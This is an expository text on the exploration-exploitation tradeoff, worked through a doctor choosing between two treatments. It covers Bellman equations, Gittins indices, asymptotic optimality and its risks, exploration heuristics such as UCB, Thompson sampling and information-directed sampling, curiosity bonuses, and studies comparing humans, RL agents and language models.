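The pilot studies and trials in the earlier examples came before the choice itself. In a bandit problem, the doctor learns about treatment B only by giving it to her own patients. Giving the first patient B instead of A lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1, the difference between the two treatments' success rates. *Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn from it, while giving up some immediate expected reward. It is worthwhile if the information raises the expected reward from later choices by more than the amount given up.

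### The belief-state equation

The doctor can't tell what the first observation is worth until she knows what she will do after each possible result, which may include more exploring. She can work this out by starting from the last patient and going backwards. To do this, she has to treat her beliefs as something her actions change, as a move in chess changes the board.

Let Vₖ(b) be the most reward that an agent with beliefs b can expect from its remaining k choices. Then:

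Vₖ(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + Σₓ P(x | b, a) · Vₖ₋₁(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, x is a result it might observe, and b′ is its posterior after that action and result. The value is zero when no choices remain. For the doctor, b is the two counts from before, r successes in n trials of B. Giving A changes neither count, while giving B adds one to n and, if the treatment works, one to r. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) give the same equation for a trial with any number of treatments in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*.

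The equation has no separate term for learning because it already includes the value of information. When an action teaches the agent something about its options, different results lead to different beliefs, and the agent can then make different choices. By Good's theorem, the value of continuing with those beliefs is, on average, at least as high as the value of continuing without the information. The difference is the value of the information, measured in units of reward. The action with the highest total therefore involves the right amount of exploration, given the agent's prior. Adding a bonus for learning to an exact solution would count the same benefit twice.

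The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* isolates the benefit of information by comparing the optimal agent with one that must act without seeing any results. In one simulation, the agent starts between two possible goals. The right one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 10, and the agent can find out which is which only by walking to a marker in another direction. The optimal agent starts by walking away from both goals, and the only benefit of its first two steps is the information they lead to. In another simulation, the agent has to find out which of three corners holds the prize. The most informative moves are also good moves for winning the prize, so exploring doesn't always mean giving up reward.

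### The treatment example, round by round

Suppose the doctor has three patients left and starts with B.

- If B fails, its expected rate drops to 1/3. She gives A to the other two patients and expects 1.2 successes from them.
- If B succeeds, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and she gives it again. If it succeeds again, she gives it to the last patient too, with an expected rate of 3/4. If it fails, its expected rate is back to 1/2 and she gives the last patient A. From these two patients she expects 2/3 + 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367 successes.

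The two cases are equally likely, so starting with B gives 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.683 = 1.783 expected successes. Treating all three patients with A gives 1.8, so she should not try B. Trying B later would be no better, because fewer patients would then benefit from what she learned.

With four patients left, the answer changes:

| Patients left | A for everyone | B first, then the best choice each time | Gain from later patients |
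|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.187 |

The last column shows the gain in the later patients' expected successes over what they would get from A. The first trial always lowers expected successes by 0.1, and the gain exceeds that once there are four patients.

With four patients left, trying treatment B is worthwhile, but a doctor who looks only one step ahead would see no reason to do it. She would assume that after one trial she must pick a treatment and give it to the other three patients. The trial would add 0.033 expected successes for each of them, or 0.1 in total, which equals the expected loss from giving the first patient B instead of A. She would therefore expect 2.4 successes whether or not she tried B. In fact, she can keep learning after B succeeds. If she gives B again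 and it fails, she can go back to A for the last two patients. B succeeds and then fails one time in six, and going back to A then adds 0.1 expected successes for each of the two patients. This raises the expected total by 0.033, which the one-step calculation leaves out.

The figure of 2.433 is an average over all the rates the doctor thinks B might have. If B's true rate is 0.9, her plan gives 3.46 expected successes. If it is 0.3, the plan gives only 1.96, and she would have done better to give everyone A. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Bayesian solution is optimal without qualification, since other designs do better in some scenarios.

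### Horizon, discounting and the spread of the prior

The more patients are left, the better A has to be before trying B stops being worthwhile. With one patient left, A's rate has to reach 0.5, B's own expected rate. The threshold rises to 0.556 with two patients, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four, which is why the doctor's choice changes between three and four. Villar and colleagues' tables give 0.811 for forty patients and 0.856 for eighty.

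A longer horizon also makes it worth persisting with B after a failure. With four patients left, the doctor should drop B after one failure. With forty left, she should try B again after one failure because A's rate is below the limit of 0.620. After two failures the limit falls to 0.488, which is below A's rate, so she should go back to A.

Many agents don't know when their last choice will be. The usual model gives a reward t rounds from now a weight of γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can represent impatience or the probability, after each round, that another will follow. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of a hundred rounds. In the treatment example, trying B becomes worthwhile when γ is above about 0.68, which corresponds to a horizon of a little over three patients.

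The spread of the prior matters because a doctor who is already fairly sure of a treatment's success rate has little left to learn about it. With γ at 0.99, an untested treatment with a uniform prior is worth trying against any known rate up to 0.870. This limit falls to 0.784 after one success and one failure, and to 0.650 after five of each, although the expected rate is still 1/2. The gap between the limit and 1/2, which is the most the doctor should give up on the next patient in order to learn, shrinks from 0.37 to 0.15. A treatment with one success in three trials has an expected rate of only 0.4, but its limit is 0.673, so the doctor should try it before one with five successes in ten.

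A wide range of possible rates makes exploring more valuable only if some of them are better than the alternative's. If the doctor knew that B's rate was between 0.3 and 0.59, she would have no reason to try it, no matter how many patients she had.

### The Gittins index

The limits for γ = 0.99 are examples of the *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as a way of comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index of an option is the sure reward per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the sure reward from now on and using the option at least once more, with the sure reward still available afterwards. It can also be written as:

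G = max_τ E[ Σ γᵗ · rₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ]

Here rₜ is the reward in round t, τ is a rule for when to stop using the option, and both sums run from round 0 until the agent stops. The rule can depend on the results so far. The index is therefore the best discounted average reward the agent can get from the option by choosing when to stop. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) also describes it as the highest price worth paying to keep playing. B's index is much higher than its expected rate because the doctor can stop giving B if it does badly and continue if it does well.

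The index matters most when there are several unknown options. As *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recounts, Richard Bellman showed in 1956 that working backwards solves the problem exactly, but the calculation is usually far too long. Gittins and his colleague Jones found another solution in 1974. Scully and Terenin repeat a story that a well-known researcher, on hearing of a solution, replied that nobody could solve that kind of problem. Gittins and Jones's solution is that the agent should use the option with the highest index in each round. It can calculate each option's index separately, as if the others did not exist.

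By Villar and colleagues' formulas, working backwards through a hundred rounds with three treatments takes about 1.1 billion steps, while the index method takes fewer than 5,000. A fourth treatment makes working backwards take far more steps but adds none to the index method, because the same table of indices serves for every treatment. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) comes with free software that calculates the index for success-or-failure results and for normally distributed rewards.

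#### Why the options can be treated separately

Richard Weber's 1992 proof helps explain this. Suppose a casino charges the agent each time it uses an option. The casino first sets the charge at the option's index, which is the highest charge at which the agent can still break even. Whenever the index falls below the charge, the casino lowers the charge to match, so the agent never has a reason to leave. Under these terms, whatever plan the agent follows, it cannot earn more in rewards, on average, than it pays in charges.

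Each option's charge can only fall over time, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does with the other options. Since earlier payments count for more, the agent pays the most in total by always using the option with the highest current charge. An agent that always uses the option with the highest index does this. It also breaks even, because it never leaves an option whose index is above its charge. Its rewards therefore equal the most that any plan could pay. Since no plan can earn more than it pays, no plan can earn more than this one.

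The index can also solve search problems. In Scully and Terenin's example, an agent has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. The first has an even chance of holding 14, and the second has a one in five chance of holding 18. Otherwise they are empty, and the agent can keep only one prize. If it could open only one box, it should choose the first, for an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for the second. But since it can open both, it should start with the second, for an expected total of 11.4 after fees, compared with 11.3 if it starts with the first. Starting with the second box costs 0.3 more in fees on average, but it gains 4 in the one case in ten where both boxes hold prizes. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it stops being worth the fee, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. An agent that starts with the higher index therefore opens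 the boxes in the right order without comparing whole plans.

#### Where the index fails

The theorem requires that an option not change while the agent isn't using it. If B's success rate drifts as the disease evolves, the doctor's belief about B changes even while she gives A. A fixed deadline causes the same problem, because each round that passes leaves every option with less time to produce rewards, whether or not the agent uses it. The deadline does no harm in the treatment example, where A is fully known and the doctor only has to decide when to stop trying B. With several unknown treatments, she can use a method that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988 to calculate an index for each that accounts for the rounds left. According to Villar and colleagues, always choosing the treatment with the highest index is typically close to optimal, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Whittle's index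 doesn't exist for some problems with options that change while unused.

The options must also be independent, so that using one teaches the agent nothing about the others. Suppose one of two levers pays 1 every time and the other costs 10 every time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A third lever pays nothing but shows which of the two is good. Its index is zero because it never pays anything. With a discount factor of 0.95, each of the other two has an index of 0.48, so an agent that follows the indices pulls one of them first and can expect a discounted total of 14.5. Pulling the third lever first would raise that to 19.

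Switching costs cause a different problem. Suppose the doctor has four patients left, and each change of treatment loses 0.03 successes because the staff must be retrained. If her ward is using A, she should stay with A, because trying B would probably mean changing twice, and the loss would outweigh the gain of 0.033. If the ward is using B, she should start with B. Since the right choice depends on the treatment already in use, no single number for B can be correct in both cases.

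Even when the Gittins index is optimal, it maximizes only the rewards that the agent counts. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 148 patients in which the standard treatment worked 30% of the time and the new one 50%. Assigning patients at random in equal numbers gave 59 successes on average. Following the index gave 70, close to the 74 expected if every patient had received the better treatment. But the probability that the trial would detect the difference fell from 81% to 36%, because only about 19 patients received the standard treatment. If thousands of later patients depend on the result, the horizon should include them, and the trial should explore more.

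### Why an optimal learner can settle on the wrong option

With four patients left, the doctor drops B if it fails the first time. There is an 8% chance that B is better than A but fails its first trial, in which case she gives A to the other three patients and never learns that B is better. In another 6% of cases, B is better but she drops it after one success and then a failure. Her reasoning is sound, because after a first failure the probability that B is better is only 16%, and three patients are too few to justify checking.

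An agent may never find the better option, even if it has no last round. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with the example of a shop that repeatedly chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. Even if the shop always makes the best choice given its beliefs, there is a positive probability that it will end up charging the wrong price forever.

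The treatment example shows why. With a discount factor of 0.99, B's index is 0.700 after one failure and 0.567 after two, so the doctor drops B if the first two patients given it don't recover. From then on she gives only A, so her beliefs about B never change. There is about a 2% chance that B is better and she drops it after two failures, not counting cases where she drops it later.

Giving up on B is reasonable even with the equivalent of a hundred patients to come. After two failures, B's expected rate is 1/4, so trying it once more would mean 0.35 fewer expected successes on that trial. The probability that B is better is 6.4%, and if it is, its rate is only 0.1 higher on average. Learning B's exact rate would therefore add about 0.63 expected successes in total, and one more trial would provide only a small part of that gain.

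*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* traces this result from Rothschild through later generalisations and adds that it holds only with discounting. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the index rule leads to complete learning. A larger discount factor makes the agent persist longer, but if the factor is below 1, a long enough run of failures will make it stop. In a related model, *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives conditions under which an agent learns the truth in the long run if and only if it spends unlimited time on the risky option.

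An agent can also stop learning while it keeps using an option that looks informative. Suppose a shop thinks it is equally likely to sell 9 − p or 15 − 3p units at price p, plus or minus some random variation. On average it expects to sell 12 − 2p, so it maximises its expected revenue by charging 3. But both formulas predict sales of 6 at that price, so its sales don't help it tell which formula is right. It earns 18 per round on average, when it could earn 20.25 by charging 4.5 if the first formula is right, or 18.75 by charging 2.5 if the second is. A patient shop would experiment with other prices, but one that discounts the future heavily enough will stay at 3 for ever.

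In 1988 the economists David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer studied this kind of problem in general. They showed that, under broad conditions, the beliefs of an agent that learns from its own actions settle in the long run, but not necessarily on the truth. The best plan leads to complete learning in only some problems. If an agent keeps repeating an action, an outsider can therefore infer only that the agent no longer expects to gain from checking, not that the action is the best one.

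### How much depends on the prior

So far the doctor's prior has given B a reasonable chance. If she starts out 99% sure that B never works, as in the earlier example, perfect information is worth only 0.0008 for each later patient, while trying B once lowers that patient's expected result by 0.595. With fewer than about 740 later patients, she will never try B, even if it actually works nine times in ten. Her prior gives that possibility a positive probability, but she never makes the observations that would raise that probability.

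Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a prior can lock in almost any behaviour in this way. The thesis is partly about AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that considers every environment a computer program could describe. One might hope that such an open-minded agent would learn to behave well from any starting point. To show that it may not, Leike constructs what he calls a *dogmatic prior*:

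1. Choose any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as always giving A.
2. For every environment, add a copy that is identical as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour. If the agent ever departs from it, the copy gives zero reward for ever.
3. Move most of the prior probability onto the copies, leaving a little on every original.

While the agent sticks to the behaviour, each environment and its copy produce the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence against the copies. Departing from the behaviour therefore always looks disastrous to it. As long as it expects more than some small reward from carrying on, carrying on is the only optimal choice, so an agent that reliably maximises expected reward will never discover its mistake.

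The theorem shows that Bayesian optimality alone doesn't guarantee good performance. It doesn't show that ordinary priors behave like this one, which nobody would choose on purpose. Leike concludes that measures of intelligence which average an agent's performance over such a prior are subjective, because the agent that scores best under one prior can score close to the worst under another.

The prior matters less in some cases. Leike reports a result of Hutter's for environments with finitely many situations, each of which the agent can always return to. A Bayesian agent in such an environment eventually acts optimally if its horizon keeps growing, because the reward it gives up by exploring everything again becomes small compared with the reward still to come. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent stuck with a suboptimal policy.

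### Learning to act optimally everywhere

Another standard for a learning agent doesn't depend on a prior. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every one of them, it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. For every environment μ in the class:

V*(μ, h) − V(μ, h) → 0

Here h is the agent's history so far, V is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, and V* is the most any agent could expect after the same history. In the *strong* version, the gap between V and V* converges to zero with probability 1, while in the *weak* version only the gap's average over time has to do so.

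Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no plan would do better from there. Bayes-optimal agents generally fail even this modest requirement when the class contains every computable environment. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau, who called the reason the "good enough effect". At some point the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring. The class includes an environment that looks the same up to that point but offers something better afterwards, and an agent in that environment never discovers the better option.

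Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a worked example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a 1/2 probability of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 in every round after that. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that the second button already works, and trying it once raises the agent's average discounted reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will ever work is only 1/103. Another try would lower the average to about 0.455, and the agent never tries the button again. If the button starts to work in round 200, the agent misses a reward of 1 in every round from then on.

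To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to keep exploring forever, although it can do so less and less often. Leike proves that an agent can be asymptotically optimal on average by using Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acting as if it were true. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal and explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. The proof covers agents with a bounded horizon. Whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal is an open question.

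#### The danger of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues object that in a dangerous world, asymptotic optimality requires an agent to take risks that will eventually destroy it. They argue that if an agent tries some sequence of actions only a limited number of times, there is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would fail in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every such sequence as long as the opportunity keeps arising.

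If one of those sequences has even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeating it makes destruction eventually certain. With a risk of 1% each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. It can avoid this only if the opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", reasoning that an agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, and they prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

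The theorem assumes that the agent can't keep earning close to the maximum reward forever in the real environment, since otherwise it might have no reason to keep exploring. It also requires the class of environments to include every computable one, however strange. An agent that had ruled out worlds where the hundredth jump off a cliff leads to paradise would not need to jump. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. Most people are willing to leave that question unsettled, so they don't meet the standard either.

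"Incapacitated" is also a broad term. Formally, an agent is incapacitated whenever it no longer gets recurring opportunities that carry at least some fixed risk of destruction. An agent whose surroundings became steadily safer could meet that definition without losing any useful ability. Cohen and colleagues accept that destruction, on some definitions, could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. Even so, the theorem shows a defect in the standard, which puts no limit on what an agent may lose while it learns.

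Much research on learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. The treatment example relies on a similar assumption, because a failure with one patient doesn't stop the doctor from treating the next. When mistakes can be permanent, the Bayesian agent's willingness to stop exploring seems more sensible. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But this protects the agent only if its prior gives the danger enough weight. An agent that thinks a fatal action is probably harmless and possibly very rewarding will still try it.

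Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it is likely to let a mentor choose the action instead, and it defers to the mentor less often as it learns. They prove that, if its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would. This is a much weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, since a mentor who never gives treatment B may leave Mentee with no evidence about it. Mentee's safety also depends on having a mentor who can be trusted not to take the dangerous actions.

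## Exploration rules that learning systems can compute

The doctor can find the best plan for treatment B by working backwards because she has only two counts to track. With ten untested treatments and a hundred patients, she could reach any of about 3 × 10²² combinations of successes and failures, and the belief-state equation requires a value for each one. The Gittins index avoids this problem only when the treatments are independent and don't change while unused.

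Most learning programs have a harder problem than the doctor's. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives, and its actions usually change its situation as well as its beliefs. An exact plan would have to cover every pairing of a situation with a set of beliefs, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) calls a hyper-state. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) notes that it is generally infeasible even to store the best plan, let alone compute it. Programs therefore use rules that need less computation, and each rule fails in ways that follow from what it leaves out.

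### Looking one step ahead

The *knowledge gradient* is the one-step calculation from the four-patient example, turned into a general rule. With k choices left, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

μₐ + (k − 1) · vₐ

Here μₐ is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, and vₐ is the EVSI of a single observation of a. The rule counts this gain once for every later choice, as if the agent would learn nothing after that observation.

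In 1998 Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and Stuart Russell introduced Bayesian Q-learning, which uses the value of perfect information instead. An action's *Q-value* is the total future reward from taking it now and acting well afterwards. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value and calculates how much it can expect to gain by learning that value exactly. The gain comes from finding that a lower-rated action is better than the top-rated one, or that the top-rated action is worse than the runner-up. The agent adds this gain to the action's expected Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum.

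One try rarely reveals an exact value, so this bonus tends to overstate what the agent will learn. To compare the two approaches in the treatment example, we can multiply the EVPI of 0.08 by the number of later patients. The table shows how many patients must be left for the doctor to try B under each rule.

| Rule | A's rate is 0.6 | A's rate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | 5 | never |
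| Exact planning | 4 | 11 |
| Perfect-information bonus | 3 | 6 |

The exact answer must lie between the other two. The doctor could run one trial and then commit to a treatment, so the knowledge gradient can't be higher than the gain from her best plan. No plan can gain more than perfect information would give her.

The "never" in the table is a serious failure. With A at 0.7, one success with B wouldn't make the doctor switch to it, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to a trial of B, however many patients are waiting. She gives everyone A and averages 0.045 fewer successes per patient than a doctor who knows B's rate. Frazier and Powell proposed fixing this by considering the value of trying an option many times in a row. This works for the doctor, but Russo and Van Roy show that it doesn't help when the agent has to combine *different* observations.

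Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 ingredients is active. A mixture of m ingredients gives a reward of 1/m if it contains the active one and nothing otherwise, and the agent can always take a sure reward of 1/2 instead. Testing half of the ingredients together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, finds the active one in ten tests. But the first of these tests leaves 512 candidates, and the sure reward still has the highest expected value, so the knowledge gradient assigns the test no value. It assigns value only to a test that could identify the active ingredient immediately. The agent therefore tests the ingredients one at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average.

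### Optimism and random sampling

Another family of rules uses *upper confidence bounds* (UCBs) instead of calculating the value of information. An option's UCB is the highest average reward that is still plausible given the results so far, and the agent picks the option with the highest bound. A bound can be high because the option has done well or because the agent knows little about it. If the option turns out to be bad, further tries lower its bound.

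The doctor could judge B by the rate she is 95% sure it doesn't exceed. Before any trials this upper bound is 0.95, so she tries B. The bound falls to 0.776 after one failure, 0.632 after two and 0.527 after three, when she goes back to A. If the confidence level stayed at 95%, she would never return to B. Standard versions of this rule avoid that by slowly raising an option's bound while it goes unused.

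In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given those beliefs. The doctor gives B to the first patient with probability 0.4, the chance that p is above 0.6. After two failures the probability is 0.064, so she next gives B about sixteen patients later on average. Each further failure makes the average wait longer, but the probability of giving B never reaches zero.

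Neither Thompson sampling nor the 95% rule depends on how many patients are left. With one patient left to treat, Thompson sampling loses 0.04 successes on average and the 95% rule loses 0.1, because both still explore when no later decision can use the information.

UCB and Thompson sampling also choose only options that might be best. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra option always gives 1/2 or less, but its exact reward identifies which of the K options gives 1. The agent should choose the extra option once and then the identified option every time. Both rules never choose the extra option, because it can't be the best, and they try the K options one after another.

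### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy designed *information-directed sampling* to deal with these cases. It uses two quantities. *Regret* is the reward that the agent loses by not having taken the best option from the start. *Information gain* is the expected change in the agent's beliefs, measured in bits or nats, and here it counts only beliefs about which option is best. In each round the agent picks the probabilities of its actions that minimise

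(expected regret in this round)² / (information gain about the best option)

In the treatment example, let E be the EVPI and d the expected loss from giving the next patient B instead of A. If the doctor gives B with probability x, her expected regret is E + d·x. Her information gain is g·x, where g is the gain from one trial. The ratio (E + d·x)²/(g·x) is lowest at

x = E / d

or at x = 1 if E is larger than d. When one option is fully known and currently looks better, the agent therefore tries the other with a probability equal to the value of perfect information divided by the immediate sacrifice. For the first patient this is 0.08/0.1, or 80%. If A's rate were 0.7, it would be 0.045/0.2, or about 23%, whereas the knowledge gradient would never try B.

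| Results for B so far | B's 95% limit | Chance of B under Thompson sampling | Chance of B under information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 40% | 80% |
| One success | 0.975 | 64% | 100% |
| One failure | 0.776 | 16% | 8% |
| Two failures | 0.632 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Three failures | 0.527 | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Information-directed sampling explores more than Thompson sampling at the start and stops exploring sooner after failures. Each failure makes option B less likely to be the better one and increases the reward the system can expect to lose by trying it again.

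Russo and Van Roy show that a rule based only on the agent's current beliefs must choose at random. If the rule is certain to pick the known option at some set of beliefs, an agent with those beliefs learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks the known option for ever. If the rule never picks the known option, the agent never stops experimenting. In both cases there is a prior for which the average loss per round never shrinks.

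They also prove a limit on total expected regret over T rounds:

expected regret ≤ √(Ψ · H · T)

H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which option is best, and Ψ is an upper limit on the ratio being minimised, which is never more than half the number of options. For the doctor, Ψ is at most 1 and H is 0.673 nats, so she would expect to lose at most 26 successes over a thousand patients, compared with 80 if she always gave A. Thompson sampling has the same guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the newer rule. The evidence in the newer rule's favour comes from examples like the revealing option, and from simulations in which it did better even on standard bandit problems.

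The limit grows more slowly than T, so the loss per patient shrinks as the number of patients rises. But the rule doesn't depend on the horizon either, so it would still give B to a single last patient 80% of the time. Calculating the information gain can also take a lot of computation. Russo and Van Roy call their proposal a design principle rather than an algorithm, because it specifies what to minimise but not the computational steps.

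### Information that changes no decision

Many learning systems add a reward for information gain of *any* kind. The agent maximises its task reward plus η times the information it gains about how its environment works, where the designer sets the weight η. The value of information is already in units of reward, but information gain here is measured in nats, so η must convert it to reward, and no single value of η is right for every decision.

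In an example from Russo and Van Roy, a shop can display any selection of its products, and the customer picks their favourite from the display and leaves a review. The best policy is to display everything. A program with a large enough bonus for learning about the customer's tastes displays everything once and learns their favourite, then removes that product to learn what they like next best. It accepts worse and worse results to learn a full ranking it has no use for. Information-directed sampling would keep displaying everything, because the agent knows from the start that this is the best policy.

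In the treatment example, the information from a trial falls much more slowly than the trial's value for choosing between A and B. The first trial of B gives 0.193 nats of information about its success rate p. After a hundred trials, another gives about 0.005 nats, roughly a fortieth as much. By then, the value of a trial has fallen, on average, to less than a two-thousandth of its initial 0.033. The total information grows without limit, because there is always another decimal place of p to learn, but the total value of the trials can't exceed 0.08.

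In the extreme case, an agent's only goal is to gain knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, discuss two such agents, based on work by Laurent Orseau. One maximises the entropy of its future observations, and the other maximises its expected information gain. These goals coincide in a world without randomness, because an observation is unpredictable only if the agent has something to learn from it. They differ in a random world, where each toss of a coin known to be fair has one bit of entropy but gives the agent no information gain.

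Leike and Hutter cite proofs that knowledge-seeking agents eventually learn their environment perfectly, which makes them useful as components of other agents. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore added knowledge-seeking to AIXI to make an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI alone is not. Leike and Hutter built a version that is *limit computable*, meaning that a program's successive answers eventually converge to the right one, though the program can't determine when it is close. This is a weak form of computability, but ordinary programs can't approximate anything that lacks it.

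### Why information bonuses fade and rewards for surprise may not

A bonus changes the task, so if it never goes away, the agent may learn a policy that earns a lot of bonus and little of the reward its designer cares about. Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus goes away under certain conditions. Their agent is learning how its next situation depends on its current situation and action, with some random noise. If its prior gives enough weight to possibilities near the truth, its posterior narrows around the truth as data accumulate. Another observation then hardly changes its beliefs, so the bonus tends to zero, and the agent's estimates of long-run reward converge to those for the original task.

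How fast this happens depends on what the agent has to learn. For one common type of prior, Caron and colleagues derive the rate

n^(−1/(2 + D/α))

where n is the number of observations, D is the number of dimensions of the situations and actions, and α measures how smooth the unknown relationship is. With α = 2 and two dimensions, halving this quantity takes eight times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes 128 times as much. The bonus can therefore persist for a very long time in a complicated environment.

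The proof assumes that the amount of data keeps growing. It doesn't show that an agent will collect those data, so it doesn't rule out an agent whose beliefs stay wrong because it has stopped collecting data.

Rewards based on surprise have no such guarantee. In a popular method, the agent gets a bonus equal to its error in predicting what happens next. This works while errors come from ignorance, but some errors remain however much the agent learns. If a doctor knows that a treatment succeeds exactly half the time, her squared error still averages 0.25 per patient. A treatment she knows always works would give her no error, so if she were rewarded for surprise, she would prefer the one that works half the time. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that finds a screen showing random images and keeps watching it.

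Information gain avoids the trap by subtracting the noise:

expected information gain = (uncertainty about the next observation) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew how the environment works)

For a noisy but well-understood process, the two terms are equal. For the first trial of B, they are 0.693 and 0.5 nats, and their difference is the 0.193 nats from before. Large systems can't calculate these terms exactly, so programmers often train several neural networks on the same data and use the disagreement between their predictions to estimate the information gain. In a small regression test by Caron and colleagues, total predictive uncertainty was highest in one very noisy region, but the networks had plenty of data there and agreed with one another, so the estimated information gain stayed low.

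### Adults, children and artificial agents in one game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs in Crafter, a simplified game like Minecraft. The researchers analysed 24 adults and 26 children (the children's average age was 9.4). Each person could play for up to 20 minutes, knew what the buttons did, and saw no score or goal. One type of program received a bonus inspired by information gain, another received a bonus for visiting varied situations, and a third received ordinary rewards for the game's hidden achievements, such as making a pickaxe. The researchers trained each type 13 times, for a million steps each.

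Adults did better than both kinds of bonus-driven program on all five measures of exploration, including achievements unlocked and how much of the map they visited. The programs needed more than a hundred times as many actions to reach similar scores. Only the program rewarded for achievements matched the adults, and only on average achievements per game, which is close to what it had been trained on.

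People's achievement scores, which reflected how well they explored, rose with the variety of situations they visited (entropy) and with *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly a player's actions determine what happens next. The scores showed no significant relation to information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

The study doesn't rule out that people seek information. It measured information gain by counting how often a player had tried each action in each situation, so pressing every useless button scored highly. As in the shop example, the flaw is that the measure gives equal credit to facts that matter and facts that don't. The empowerment measure treated untried actions as having no predictable effect, so some of its steady rise would come from experience alone. Most of the players also had a head start, since 77% of the children and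 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, while the programs began with no information about what a tree or a pickaxe is for.

### When further thinking is worth its cost

An agent can also learn by thinking. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of computation as an action whose result the agent can't foresee. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent chooses after it, minus the expected utility of the action it would take now, minus the utility lost to the delay.

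Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6 with one move and 0.5 with another. Searching the second move more deeply would change its estimate to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. Half the time the program would switch and gain 0.1, so the search is worth 0.05, not counting the time it takes. If the search could only change the estimate to 0.58 or 0.42, it would be worth nothing, because the program would play the first move either way. Searching is also worth nothing when there is only one legal move, however uncertain the position.

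This is the EVSI formula again, and it has the same problems as other one-step rules. Two searches may be worthless separately but valuable together. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so at some point the program has to rely on a rule it doesn't evaluate. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes the agent has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports.

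### Language models on bandit problems

A language model such as GPT or Gemini picks its next action by generating text, with no explicit table of beliefs. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether such models explore sensibly on two simple bandit problems, using a prompt that contained a written record of every earlier choice and reward. It compared them with a UCB rule and Thompson sampling, which did best with the same uniform prior that the doctor uses. In preliminary tests, the models didn't perform better when they were encouraged to explore efficiently or told the maximum number of trials, which is one of the most important facts for an ideal planner.

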